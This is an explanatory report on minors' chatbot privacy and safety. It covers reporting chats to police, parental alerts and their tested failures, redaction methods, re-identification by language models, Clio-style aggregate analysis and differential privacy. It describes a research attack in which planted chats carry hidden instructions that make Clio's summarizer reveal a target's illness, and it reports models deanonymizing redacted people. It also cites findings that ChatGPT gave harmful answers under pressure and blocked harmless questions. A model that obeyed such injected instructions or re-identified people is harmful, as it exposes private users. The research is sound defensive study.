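The base rates are a strong reason not to report every frightening message, but OpenAI's old threshold was probably too strict. Few teenagers would type a target, a method and a time, so waiting for all three would miss many real threats. A better rule would let a reviewer escalate any serious threat of harm to other people. A clinician or another specialist in violence would then have to read enough of the history to judge the threat before the company calls the police. When someone appears to be in immediate danger, the company should call the police first and finish the review later.

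CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, describes talks about letting Canadian experts outside OpenAI assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether to notify the police. It also argues that restricting minors' access to chatbots would not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behavior from a user of any age. Outside experts would be less worried about OpenAI's reputation, but involving them would mean more people read the chats, so they should work under the same access controls as the company's reviewers.

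The report to the police should contain the user's identity, the threatening messages and the context needed to understand them. For the boy with the violent stepfather, that context includes the beatings, and it may be better to contact a child protection agency first. Officers don't need six months of his questions about sex, drugs or homework. If they later want the rest for an investigation, they can ask a judge for a warrant.

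O'Leary promised that OpenAI would work with Canada on transparency about its reports to the police. The most useful figures would be how many minors the company reported and in how many cases the police found a real threat. A count of reports alone would include false alarms, so a less accurate system could look more vigilant.

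## Should parents be able to read a teenager's chats?

A parent can often help a teenager in trouble sooner than the police can, and with less harm. But the parent has to know about the trouble, and US federal law gives parents a clear right to see a chatbot company's records only while the child is under 13.

### What the law lets parents see

COPPA requires companies to give parents a reasonable way to review the personal information collected from a child and to refuse its further use, as the eCFR sets out. The company must first make sure that the person asking is the parent. The father of an 11-year-old could use this right to see what his daughter wrote to a chatbot. It is less clear whether he could demand the chatbot's replies, because the company generated them rather than collecting them from her. He can't review anything the company has already deleted.

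Once a child turns 13, a parent's rights depend on where the family lives and who runs the service. Texas's SCOPE Act lets parents review and download the personal information that certain online services hold about a user under 18. It mainly covers services that let users interact with each other, so it applies more clearly to Character.AI than to a private conversation with ChatGPT. If a school keeps students' chats, they may count as education records, which US parents can normally inspect until the student turns 18. In the EU and the UK, the right to see personal data belongs to the young person, and a company may refuse a parent's request if the teenager is mature enough to decide. Scottish law presumes that children have this maturity from age 12.

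The mother of the 14-year-old who asked ChatGPT about his meals would therefore probably have to sue to make OpenAI show her the conversation. Unless her son shows it to her, she depends on the parental controls the company has chosen to build.

### Transcripts, summaries and alerts

Companies can tell parents about a teenager's chats in three main ways:

| Design | What the parent gets | What the boy's mother might see |
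|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Every message and reply | His questions about meals, ChatGPT's answers, and everything else he discussed |
| Topic summary | The subjects of the chats, without the text | "Food, homework, friendships" |
| Alert | A warning when the company detects a serious risk | "Possible disordered eating", or nothing |

Bondu, the maker of the talking dinosaur, gave parents full transcripts, and the portal it built for them exposed the chats. The large chatbot companies have mostly avoided giving parents transcripts. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents who supervise a teenager's account would be able to see the topics the teenager discusses with its AI. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email showing how long a teenager had spent on the app and with which characters, but nothing the teenager had written. Google lets parents turn Gemini on or off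 for a child under 13 and notifies them when the child first uses it.

OpenAI alerts parents to certain safety concerns instead of letting them read the chats. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, the company can then notify the parent if trained reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern or behavior that may be associated with disordered eating, or if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. The notification briefly describes the type of concern and may include links to support. It never includes the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript either. Either person can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does so.

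If the boy had linked his account to his mother's, she might have learned that something was wrong with his eating, but she wouldn't have learned whether ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice or urged him to see a doctor.

Linking also lets a parent stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's chats. Training is on by default, so the parent has to change a setting. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, an earlier version of the same help page, listed training as off by default.

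The CHAT Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would require companion chatbot companies to link a minor's account to a parent's and immediately tell the parent about any interaction involving suicidal thoughts. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. Read literally, the bill could require an alert when a student says a poem she is studying reminds her of a bad week last year.

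### The test of four linked accounts

In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until this year, tested OpenAI's alerts for a report titled *Safety Not Found*. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes the method. Researchers created accounts for four fictional 13-year-olds, one each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent account at least a day before the test. From each account, they asked the free version of ChatGPT the same 30 questions, starting a new conversation for each one. Ten questions were about eating disorders, ten about substance abuse, and ten about suicide and self-harm.

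The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the 71 conversations that had started safely, often claiming that the question was for homework or fiction. They got a harmful answer in 49 of those, bringing the total to 98, or 82%. OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through, and the researchers counted its unfinished conversations as safe. These percentages measure how ChatGPT handles difficult questions from a persistent user, not how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer.

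The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish account later received a second. The American and Canadian accounts received no warnings, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. None of the four accounts received a warning about eating disorders, even though the researchers judged half of the first answers on that subject harmful.

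*OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the center's announcement as carried by Newsroom America, says that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That makes the system sound worse than it was, because OpenAI doesn't offer alerts about substance abuse, and a parent who has already received one warning may not need another for every conversation. The more serious finding is that the same 30 questions led to warnings for two parents and none for the other two. Four accounts are too few to tell whether the country mattered or whether different reviewers made different decisions.

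OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the center's method isn't applied consistently across AI products. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why two parents heard nothing.

### Why did the alerts fail?

*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a larger test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no parent alerts. Only accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics triggered alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) puts the total at two. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that even an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder triggered no alerts on the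 new accounts.

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. But OpenAI told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI's help page warns that alerts may take a few hours to start after accounts are linked.

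The four-account test casts doubt on both explanations. The British and Irish accounts were new and got alerts within minutes, so an account doesn't need weeks of history. The American and Canadian accounts had been linked for at least a day, so a delay of a few hours can't explain why they got no alerts. OpenAI may still be right about many of the institute's accounts. But a family that links its accounts during a crisis would face the same delay and might not know about it.

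Alerts that do arrive can be slow. In an earlier test, Common Sense Media found that they often took more than 24 hours.

### The case for letting parents read

Parents know things about a teenager that a company's reviewer doesn't. Suppose a boy who has stopped eating lunch asks a chatbot how many calories are in a sandwich. The question looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know about the lunches, but his mother could make the connection at once, and she is responsible for taking him to a doctor. A parent who reads the chats also doesn't have to rely on a classifier to flag the danger.

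If Adam Raine's parents had been able to read his chats with ChatGPT, they might have intervened months before he died. That is the best argument for giving parents access to transcripts, and no privacy principle refutes it.

Being able to read the transcripts might still not have helped the Raines. Their complaint describes hundreds of chats a day by the end, more than any parent could read. Parents who had no reason to worry probably wouldn't have looked. Adam might also have opened a second account if he had known they could read his chats.

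### The case against

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child applies to everyone under 18. Article 16 protects them from arbitrary interference with their privacy, including by their parents. Article 5 recognizes parents' right to guide a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". In 2021 the UN committee that monitors the convention said that when parents monitor a child's digital activity, they should do so proportionately and take account of those capacities. By that standard, a parent could reasonably look through a nine-year-old's chats but would need a specific reason to read a 16-year-old's. The US has never ratified the convention, so it doesn't bind American companies at home.

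The UK's Children's Code states that a service that lets parents monitor a child should show the child an obvious sign when this is happening. A teenager who can see the sign can at least decide what to write.

Some teenagers would be in danger if their parents read their chats. If a boy told a chatbot that his stepfather beats him, the stepfather could read it. A gay teenager could lose the chance to decide when to tell the family. School monitoring software has already outed students. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 29% of LGBTQ students said that they or a student they knew had been outed because of the software. Several students may have been describing the same case, so the share who were outed themselves is probably much lower.

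Showing parents topic summaries instead of full chats doesn't solve this problem. The words "sexual orientation" in a weekly summary would reveal as much as the conversation. A summary can also leave out what a parent needs to know, since "food" could mean a recipe or a plan to stop eating.

### Research on parental monitoring

Teenagers whose parents know more about their lives tend to be safer. In a 2021 survey of US high school students by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 86% said their parents usually knew where they were going and with whom, and these students were less likely to report suicidal thoughts. This association does not by itself show that parents should watch more closely.

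Parents learn much of what they know about their teenagers' lives from the teenagers themselves. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr surveyed 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. What parents knew depended more on what the teenagers volunteered than on the parents' questions or rules. Teenagers behaved better when their parents knew more, but this link also came mainly from the teenagers' willingness to talk. Teenagers who are doing well may have less to hide, so the study doesn't prove that openness kept them out of trouble.

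Snooping may even leave parents knowing less about their teenagers. Skyler Hawk and colleagues followed nearly 500 Dutch teenagers and their parents. They reported in 2013 that when teenagers felt their parents had invaded their privacy, they became more secretive, and their parents knew less about them a year later. Repeated measurements of the same families make this better evidence than a single survey, but something else in the family could have caused both the snooping and the secrecy.

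In a 2018 survey of 215 pairs of parents and teenagers, led by Arup Ghosh, teenagers whose parents used monitoring apps reported more online risks, including harassment and unwanted sexual messages. Parents may have installed the apps because of those problems, so we can't conclude that the apps caused them.

None of these studies looked at chatbot transcripts. They mostly measured everyday risks, but a parent reading a chat may be trying to prevent a death. The studies support not reading a teenager's chats by default, with an exception when there is a specific reason to fear serious harm.

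### Do alerts meet both concerns?

In principle, an alert follows that rule well. A teenager can ask about sex, religion or a fight with a parent without the parent reading the chat, and the parent hears only about a serious danger. The Wisconsin survey of girls at family planning clinics suggests that some teenagers would still avoid a service that might contact their parents. Fewer are likely to do so if the company limits alerts to emergencies and explains them in advance.

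An alert protects a teenager only if a parent has linked their accounts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many families have linked accounts, how long notifications take, or how often the system misses a case.

Parents may also take the lack of an alert as a sign that their teenager is safe. Suppose 1,000 parents have linked their accounts, 20 of their teenagers are in serious danger, and alerts reach the parents of ten. Ten of the other 990 teenagers are still in danger, so hearing nothing lowers a parent's estimate of the risk, on average, from 2% to about 1%. A mother who has noticed that her son skips lunch shouldn't be reassured by that.

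*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (January 2026) found that parents often weren't told about the safety warnings their child saw, and that four categories of risk produced no notifications at all. It recommends sending parents a short summary whenever the child sees a warning. That would close the gap, but it would also report a teenager who asked an awkward question about sex and got a cautious answer. The study also found that ChatGPT sometimes blocked harmless questions, so some summaries would alert parents to harmless questions.

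False alarms have drawbacks even when the subject is serious. When the alerts launched, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) argued that it is better to warn a parent when there is no real danger than to stay silent. That is reasonable for most families, since the result is usually an uncomfortable conversation, but much less so if the parent is the danger. OpenAI's help page describes no exception for a teenager who fears the linked parent, and unlinking the accounts would notify that parent.

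OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature already lets an adult user choose someone for the company to notify about a serious suicide risk. A teenager could name a second adult in the same way, such as an aunt or a school counselor, when linking accounts with a parent. If the messages suggested that the parent was hurting the teenager, the reviewer could contact that adult or a child protection agency instead. Reviewers would sometimes get this wrong, but sending every alert to the parent would always be a mistake when the parent is the one causing harm.

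### What a company must store to check an alert

If an alert never arrives, a parent or an auditor needs to find out where the process failed. The company can answer most of the questions without keeping what the teenager wrote:

| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Could the parent receive alerts? | When the accounts were linked, when alerts became active, and the age category at the time |
| Did the software notice the danger? | The time of the flag, its score, and the classifier's version |
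| Did a person review it? | When the reviewer opened the case, the decision, and the reason |
| Did the warning reach the parent? | The wording, the time, how the company sent it, and whether it arrived |
| Was the decision right? | The flagged messages and enough of the chat to understand them |

Only the last record contains the conversation. The company could delete that text after 180 days, as in the sample retention clause, and keep the rest for a year to measure delays and compare reviewers. It should replace the teenager's name in those records with a case number, because a self-harm flag is sensitive even without the text.

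The company has to keep the same records when a reviewer decides against alerting a parent as when it sends an alert. If it saved only the alerts it sent, an auditor could count the false alarms but couldn't find cases where a reviewer should have alerted a parent and didn't. The auditor would still need test accounts or a sample of ordinary chats to find conversations that the software never flagged.

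OpenAI could show how this works with the four accounts from *Safety Not Found*. It could publish when its software flagged each conversation, whether a reviewer saw it, and why the American and Canadian parents heard nothing. This would not expose any real child's private chats, because the teenagers were imaginary.

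## How well does redaction protect a child?

When a real teenager's chats have to go to an auditor, the company usually redacts them first, removing or replacing the details that identify someone. OpenAI did something similar with the 20 million conversations it gave to the newspapers' lawyers.

### Five methods

Suppose the 14-year-old who asked ChatGPT about his meals had written this:

> hey its liam, i swim for northfield high. since my parents split in march ive skipped lunch 4 days a week, is that ok? my number is 555-0142

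**Pattern matching** looks for text with a known shape, such as a phone number or an email address. Shape alone is often poor evidence of what the text is. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) reports that a public dataset labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport.

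A company can also search for details it already knows, such as the name on the account. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) did this with the ChatGPT conversations of students in an AI course. It removed text that matched common patterns or the class roster, 6,413 possible exposures in all, but doesn't guarantee that it found everything. This kind of search also misses people the company doesn't know about. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) gives the example of a résumé, which names the applicant's references too. In a child's chat, the other people named would be friends and relatives.

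**Named-entity recognition** uses a model trained on labeled examples to mark names, places and organizations. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, combines it with pattern matching. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) shows that Presidio can catch the name in "hey Olivia" but miss it in "hey olivia", which is a serious weakness with teenagers who rarely use capitals.

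A **language model** can redact details that have no fixed form, either by marking what to remove or by writing a new version of the message. In the tests in *REDACT* (2026), Presidio caught 7% of the most sensitive details, while GPT-4.1 caught 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 77%. But if the model runs on another company's servers, redacting the chat means sending out the unredacted text, an objection *SurrogateShield* (2026) raises to cloud redaction services.

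**Consistent pseudonyms** replace a real name with the same invented one everywhere, such as Liam with Noah, so a reviewer can still follow who did what. Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) call this strategy "hidden in plain sight" in *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)*. If the software misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones.

**Synthetic transcripts** replace the real conversation with an invented one about a similar problem. In *DialogPII*, Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write therapy sessions, emergency calls and other dialogues, but had to correct many by hand because the model kept repeating the same names, places and plots.

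| Method | What might remain of Liam's message |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Everything except the phone number |
| Named-entity recognition | The swimming, the separation and the lunches, and perhaps "liam" |
| Rewriting | "A student athlete whose parents recently separated asks if skipping lunch most days is safe" |
| Consistent pseudonyms | "hey its noah, i swim for eastbrook high", with the rest nearly unchanged |
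| Synthetic transcript | An invented runner asks about skipping breakfast |

### Pseudonymous and anonymous data

Under the GDPR, data are pseudonymous if someone needs additional information, kept separately, to connect them to a person, such as a list showing that Noah is Liam. Data are anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

The GDPR covers pseudonymous records because they can still expose the people they describe. A company must protect these records, limit how long it keeps them and respond to requests to erase them. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous records, so a company could keep those forever. In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that the same file can be personal data for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone.

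Zhou and colleagues explain that US schools may disclose de-identified records if there is no reasonable basis to believe that what remains identifies a student. The US health privacy rules offer a checklist of 18 identifiers to remove, including names, exact dates and phone numbers. Companies outside health care often use this list because it is easy to follow, but it doesn't cover details such as a child's swim team or their parents' separation, which can help identify the child.

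### How much does the software catch?

The closest tests to a child's chatbot log use online math tutoring. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Redact or Keep?*, tested several systems on 200 tutoring conversations with school students, in which people had already marked the identifying details. Their best system works in two steps. Small models and patterns mark anything that might identify someone, and a larger language model then reads the surrounding conversation and decides whether to remove each item. These are the shares of identifying details that three systems caught:

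| System | Shorter conversations | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' best system | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| Presidio | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the whole conversation at once | 77.0% | 38.9% |

The drop in Gemini's score matters for long logs like Adam Raine's, which ran for months. Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller language model the same way, and it caught 54% of the details in the shortest conversations and 11% in the longest. A company that redacts with a language model should therefore give it short passages.

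Kizilcec and colleagues also report catching 97.7%. But the two papers share several researchers and apparently the same 100 test transcripts, so this isn't independent confirmation.

OpenAI released a redaction model, Privacy Filter, in April 2026 and reports that it caught 98% of the identifying details in a synthetic benchmark. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested it on other synthetic text and found that it caught fewer: 84% in customer support messages, 82% in medical questions and 81% in legal ones. Uppala counted a detail as missed if the filter marked only part of it, which may explain some of the gap. The filter did worst on names.

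None of these tests used minors' conversations with a chatbot, and there appears to be no published detection rate for such conversations. The tutoring students were writing to human tutors about math, and in the longer conversations more than 99% of the identifying details were names. A teenager describing a family breakup reveals identifying details other than names, so 97% is probably optimistic for a chatbot log.

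### What a 97% catch rate means for one chat

Suppose the software has a 97% chance of catching each identifying detail, and a chat contains 20 of them. If its errors are independent, it has about a 54% chance (0.97^20) of catching all 20. Out of 1,000 such chats, about 456 would still contain at least one identifying detail. With a catch rate of 82%, the software would catch every detail in only about 2% of the chats. To catch every detail in 99% of them, it would need a catch rate of 99.95%.

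Real errors aren't independent, since software that misses "liam" once will often miss it again. In the extreme case, where the software catches either all 20 details in a chat or none, 97% of chats would be fully redacted and the other 3% would expose everything. A company can reduce the problem by searching the whole chat for any name the software has found once. This helps if the 20 details are one name repeated, but not if they are 20 different facts.

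A human check also helps. If a person catches 80% of the identifying details the software misses, the chance that none remain rises from 54% to about 89%. Yu and colleagues used this kind of check on chats that teenagers donated to them. But the checker has to read the child's unredacted words, so the company should count that person as another reader and apply the same access controls.

These calculations treat every detail that redaction misses as equally dangerous, even though a full name next to a school could identify a child immediately and "alex" on its own identifies hardly anyone.

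### Why removing names is not enough

Liam's school has 1,200 students, and 40 of them swim. If one student in 40 has parents who separated that spring, and swimming has nothing to do with separation, only about one student fits both descriptions. To identify Liam from the redacted chat, a stranger would first have to work out which school he attends, which a teammate's parent would already know.

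Redaction software often leaves indirect clues to a child's identity in place. OpenAI's filter has eight categories, including names, addresses, private dates and passwords, but none for schools, sports or family events. According to its model card, the filter's training is meant to preserve context that isn't strongly linked to a person (OpenAI, 2026). Roller and colleagues only partly covered indirect clues, because these are hard to label consistently.

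The clues can also be far apart. Liam might mention swimming in January, his parents in March and a twin sister in May. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues via Entity-Aware Evidence Accumulation* (2026) points out that software that checks one message at a time can't detect such details adding up. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for researchers who interview students in classrooms, tells them to remove names and any combination of attributes that could identify a child, and to have a person check any automated redaction.

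Changing Liam's name to Noah doesn't change the way he types, which can also help identify him. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) lists habits such as never capitalizing sentences among the details that can help match an anonymous writer to a known one.

### Re-identification by language models

Identifying the person behind a redacted record, known as re-identification, used to take a skilled investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could do it automatically. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, and removed the identifying details from summaries of their posts. The model correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and picked the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never tried to hide their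 identities, so they were probably easier to identify than most.

The researchers also tested the model on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted and published. The model appears to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who described their past research, though nobody could fully verify the matches.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested redaction more directly. They generated 822 interviews based on public information about real people, so they knew whom each one described. The five best model setups each identified about 48% of the people. Wen and Li then took 143 of the interviews that at least one model had solved, and protected them in different ways:

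| Protection | Average success rate of the models |
|---|---|
| The interviews as first tested | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names and similar details | 62.0% |
| Presidio masks them, then a model rewords the text | 45.9% |
| A trained model removes the phrases most likely to identify someone | 35.1% |
| A model replaces identifying facts with false ones | 34.2% |

After the redaction tool Presidio masked the names, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of the interviews. Some models treated false facts in the transcripts as transcription errors and still named the right person. Several of the successful models are free to download, so one AI company can't prevent this by making its own chatbot refuse.

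The results also show that a synthetic transcript isn't automatically anonymous. A language model wrote all these interviews, but other models could still identify many of the people because the facts about them were real. If a company tells a model to "write a similar conversation" about Liam, the new conversation may still include his swimming and the separation.

These percentages don't apply directly to children. Everyone in the AgentDoxx interviews had said on Reddit who they were and had a public web page. When Wen and Li examined all 1,250 interviews with professionals that Anthropic had published, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. A 14-year-old usually has a smaller public record than a professional, so a stranger with a language model might have more trouble identifying one. But the people most able to hurt a child with a leaked chat are often classmates and relatives,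 who know things that aren't on the web.

Wrong guesses can do harm too. In many cases where a model had found the right name but chose another, it named a specific, uninvolved person. At a school, it could name the wrong swimmer, who would then have to deny having an eating disorder.

### What redaction removes from the evidence

Roller and colleagues count ages, quantities, medications and words such as "father" as personal information. Software that followed their list could turn Liam's question into "since my [relation] split in [date] ive skipped lunch [frequency], is that ok?" A reviewer couldn't tell whether he had skipped lunch once or for a month, so they couldn't judge whether ChatGPT's answer was dangerous.

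Redacting family details can remove information a reviewer needs to judge the chatbot's response. "My stepfather hit me" and "my brother hit me" may call for different responses, but both become "my [relation] hit me". Age is often the main evidence in a case about a minor. If a child typed "im 11" and the chatbot carried on, a reviewer needs to see that the child stated an age and when. The company can replace the number with an age band, but it should mark where the child gave it.

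Redaction software also removes things that don't identify anyone. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,000 math tutoring sessions that a tutoring company had redacted with Presidio. About 65% of the 4,648 messages with redactions had at least one that was wrong. In one message, the software had apparently mistaken the digits of a division answer for a driver's license number. It could remove a dose or a calorie count from a chatbot's reply in the same way.

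Rewriting is the riskiest method for an investigation, because disputes are often about the exact words. Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI draw opposite conclusions from the same messages. A paraphrase such as "the chatbot discouraged him from telling his family" would favor one side's interpretation.

*Redakto* (2026) reports that redacted text remained useful for a variety of tasks. A good summary may not need Liam's school or even his age. But a safety reviewer has to judge whether an answer was right for Liam, and that can depend on how old he is.

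People also disagree about what to remove. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. They agreed with the researchers 89.4% of the time about details that always need removing, but only 47.7% of the time about details whose sensitivity depends on context. A company should therefore write rules for each kind of review, instead of letting each reviewer or program decide whether to keep a word like "stepfather".

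### When to keep a sealed original

A redacted log is enough when no single child's case depends on it. Otherwise, the company needs an encrypted, unredacted copy that staff can open only for a stated reason and with a second person's approval.

| Use | What the company should provide |
|---|---|
| Counting how often safeguards fail | Redacted chats with age bands, quantities and family roles left in |
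| Research by outsiders | The same, in a secure room and never as a download |
| Training reviewers and testing new models | Synthetic chats with invented facts |
| Publishing an example | An invented chat |
| Answering a parent's complaint | The sealed original |
| Deciding whether a child is in danger now | The original chat, without waiting for redaction |
| A lawsuit or a coroner's investigation | The sealed original, with redacted copies for people who don't need the names |

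Some redacted chats will make no sense to an auditor without the missing details. The company can give each chat a random case number, so that an authorized person can look up the original and answer the auditor's question, such as whether the child was under 13, without revealing the child's name.

The case number also makes the redacted copy pseudonymous, at least for the company. If Liam asks for his data to be erased, the company must look for both the original and the redacted copy. Even after the company destroys the original on schedule, the redacted copy isn't anonymous, because a classmate could still recognize the swimmer whose parents split in March. The company should give the redacted copy its own deletion date and keep only the counts and the invented tests after that.

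## Can safety be checked without reading the conversations?

An auditor who reads redacted chats still sees what children said in private. In aggregate analysis, software processes the conversations, and people see only counts or descriptions of large groups. An auditor could learn how many minors ask a chatbot about skipping meals, and how often its answers are dangerous, without reading any child's messages.

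### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe in detail. Suppose Liam's question about skipping lunch is one of 100,000 conversations in a sample:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to omit private details, so Liam's message might become "asks whether skipping lunch is safe".
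2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Similar answers get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means groups conversations whose numbers are close together. Liam's might join a few hundred others about skipping meals.
4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts, so a hundred chats from one lonely teenager would not survive as a group.
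5. A larger model reads a sample of the short answers in each remaining group and writes a title and summary.
6. A model checks the summaries and removes any that contain private information. Analysts see only the rest.

The whole process cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations. Clio put 94% of 19,476 invented chats about ordinary subjects in the right broad category. It did the same for 84% of invented chats about harmful subjects, although the researchers think the lower quality of those chats explains part of the difference.

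Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. A model scored how concerning each conversation was, and staff compared the scores with how often the classifiers had flagged each group of conversations. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. They had also wrongly flagged conversations about résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A company could use the same comparison to check whether its classifier misses minors' conversations about fasting, unless the scoring model misses them too.

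For this kind of safety work, however, Anthropic switched off some of Clio's privacy protections. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety staff see even small groups of conversations, get results without the final privacy check, and can trace those results to individual accounts. When a group looks suspicious, a few authorized employees may read the conversations. Clio helped them decide which conversations to read, but they still had to read some.

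Other companies have built similar systems. OpenAI's system sorts redacted chats into preset categories and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, according to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026). Preset categories are less likely to leak a private detail than a free-text summary, but they can't reveal a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Tests and attacks

To test Clio's privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and none of the final summaries contained any such information. The rating model was 98% accurate on a separate set of examples. Nobody in this test was trying to trick the system.

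Annamalai and colleagues tried an attack on Clio in which someone who knows a person's age, gender and one symptom wants to learn what illness the person told the chatbot about. If Clio drops groups with fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker sends 49 that mention the same age, gender and symptom. The target's chat brings the total to 50, so Clio keeps the group. The attacker's chats also contain hidden instructions telling the summarizing model to reveal the illness.

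The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, using invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. With Anthropic's models, the attacker identified the illness in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details. A more cautious attack, which answered only when a summary revealed an illness, succeeded in 17% of cases and was never wrong. With Qwen, a family of Chinese models, it succeeded in about 64% of cases.

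The attack gets much harder as the sample grows. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version recovered 26% of illnesses among 1,000 other chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. But Clio's final check approved all 163 summaries from which the researchers had extracted an illness, and gave more than half of them its top privacy score.

In 2026, Anthropic had privacy researchers at Imperial College London test a real data release. They spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published summaries and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic considers planted chats impractical because it announces which weeks it sampled only after a study ends. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the plans earlier, and that the audit did not rule out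 their attack.

Both sides are partly right, because the danger depends on the sample. If a study uses one in every 1,000 conversations, an attacker would have to send about 50,000 chats to get 50 into the sample, and the target's chat would have only a 0.1% chance of being there. But a safety audit might include every flagged conversation with a minor, which would remove both obstacles. Classmates and relatives may also know a teenager's age and symptoms, so a company should show the results of such an audit to a few auditors and not publish the summaries.

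Summaries can also leak private details without any attack. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other distinctive text in 3,000 invented conversations. When summaries quoted example chats, planted text appeared in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per group and removing text that matched known patterns stopped every leak. But the filter had been given the patterns of the planted text, and it would probably miss an identifying description such as "the swimmer whose parents split in March". The defense also removed 41% of the groups, so an audit could miss a new kind of harm, which may first appear in a small group.

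Even a table of numbers can reveal a hidden case. Suppose a company reports that, of 100 minors who asked about fasting, 70 got safe answers and 29 got doubtful ones. It withholds the number who got dangerous answers because that number is small, but anyone can subtract and find that it is one.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of deduction by adding random noise to published results. It sets a mathematical limit on how much any result can depend on one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*, a program *M* must satisfy:

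Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for that protection to fail, and it can be zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding or removing one child's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7.

Suppose a company wants to publish how many children got dangerous diet advice last month. The true number is 100, and each child counts at most once. The company adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which usually produces numbers close to zero and occasionally larger ones. The scale of the noise is the most that one child can change the count, divided by the privacy parameter ε. If ε is 1, the scale is also 1, and the typical error (the standard deviation, which is √2 times the scale) is about 1.4. The company might publish 99 or 101, which is accurate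 enough for an audit, and nobody could tell from it whether a particular child was counted.

If the true count were three, the same noise would make the published count wrong by at least 1.5, half the true count, about 22% of the time (e^−1.5). An auditor who saw the published count rise from two to four couldn't tell whether the true count had changed.

The protection also depends on counting each child only once. If the company counted conversations and one child could have 30 of them, it would need 30 times as much noise for the same protection, and the typical error would be about 42. Publishing repeatedly weakens the protection because the values of ε add up. For a child who appears in twelve monthly counts at ε = 1, the total is ε = 12, which allows the child's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 160,000.

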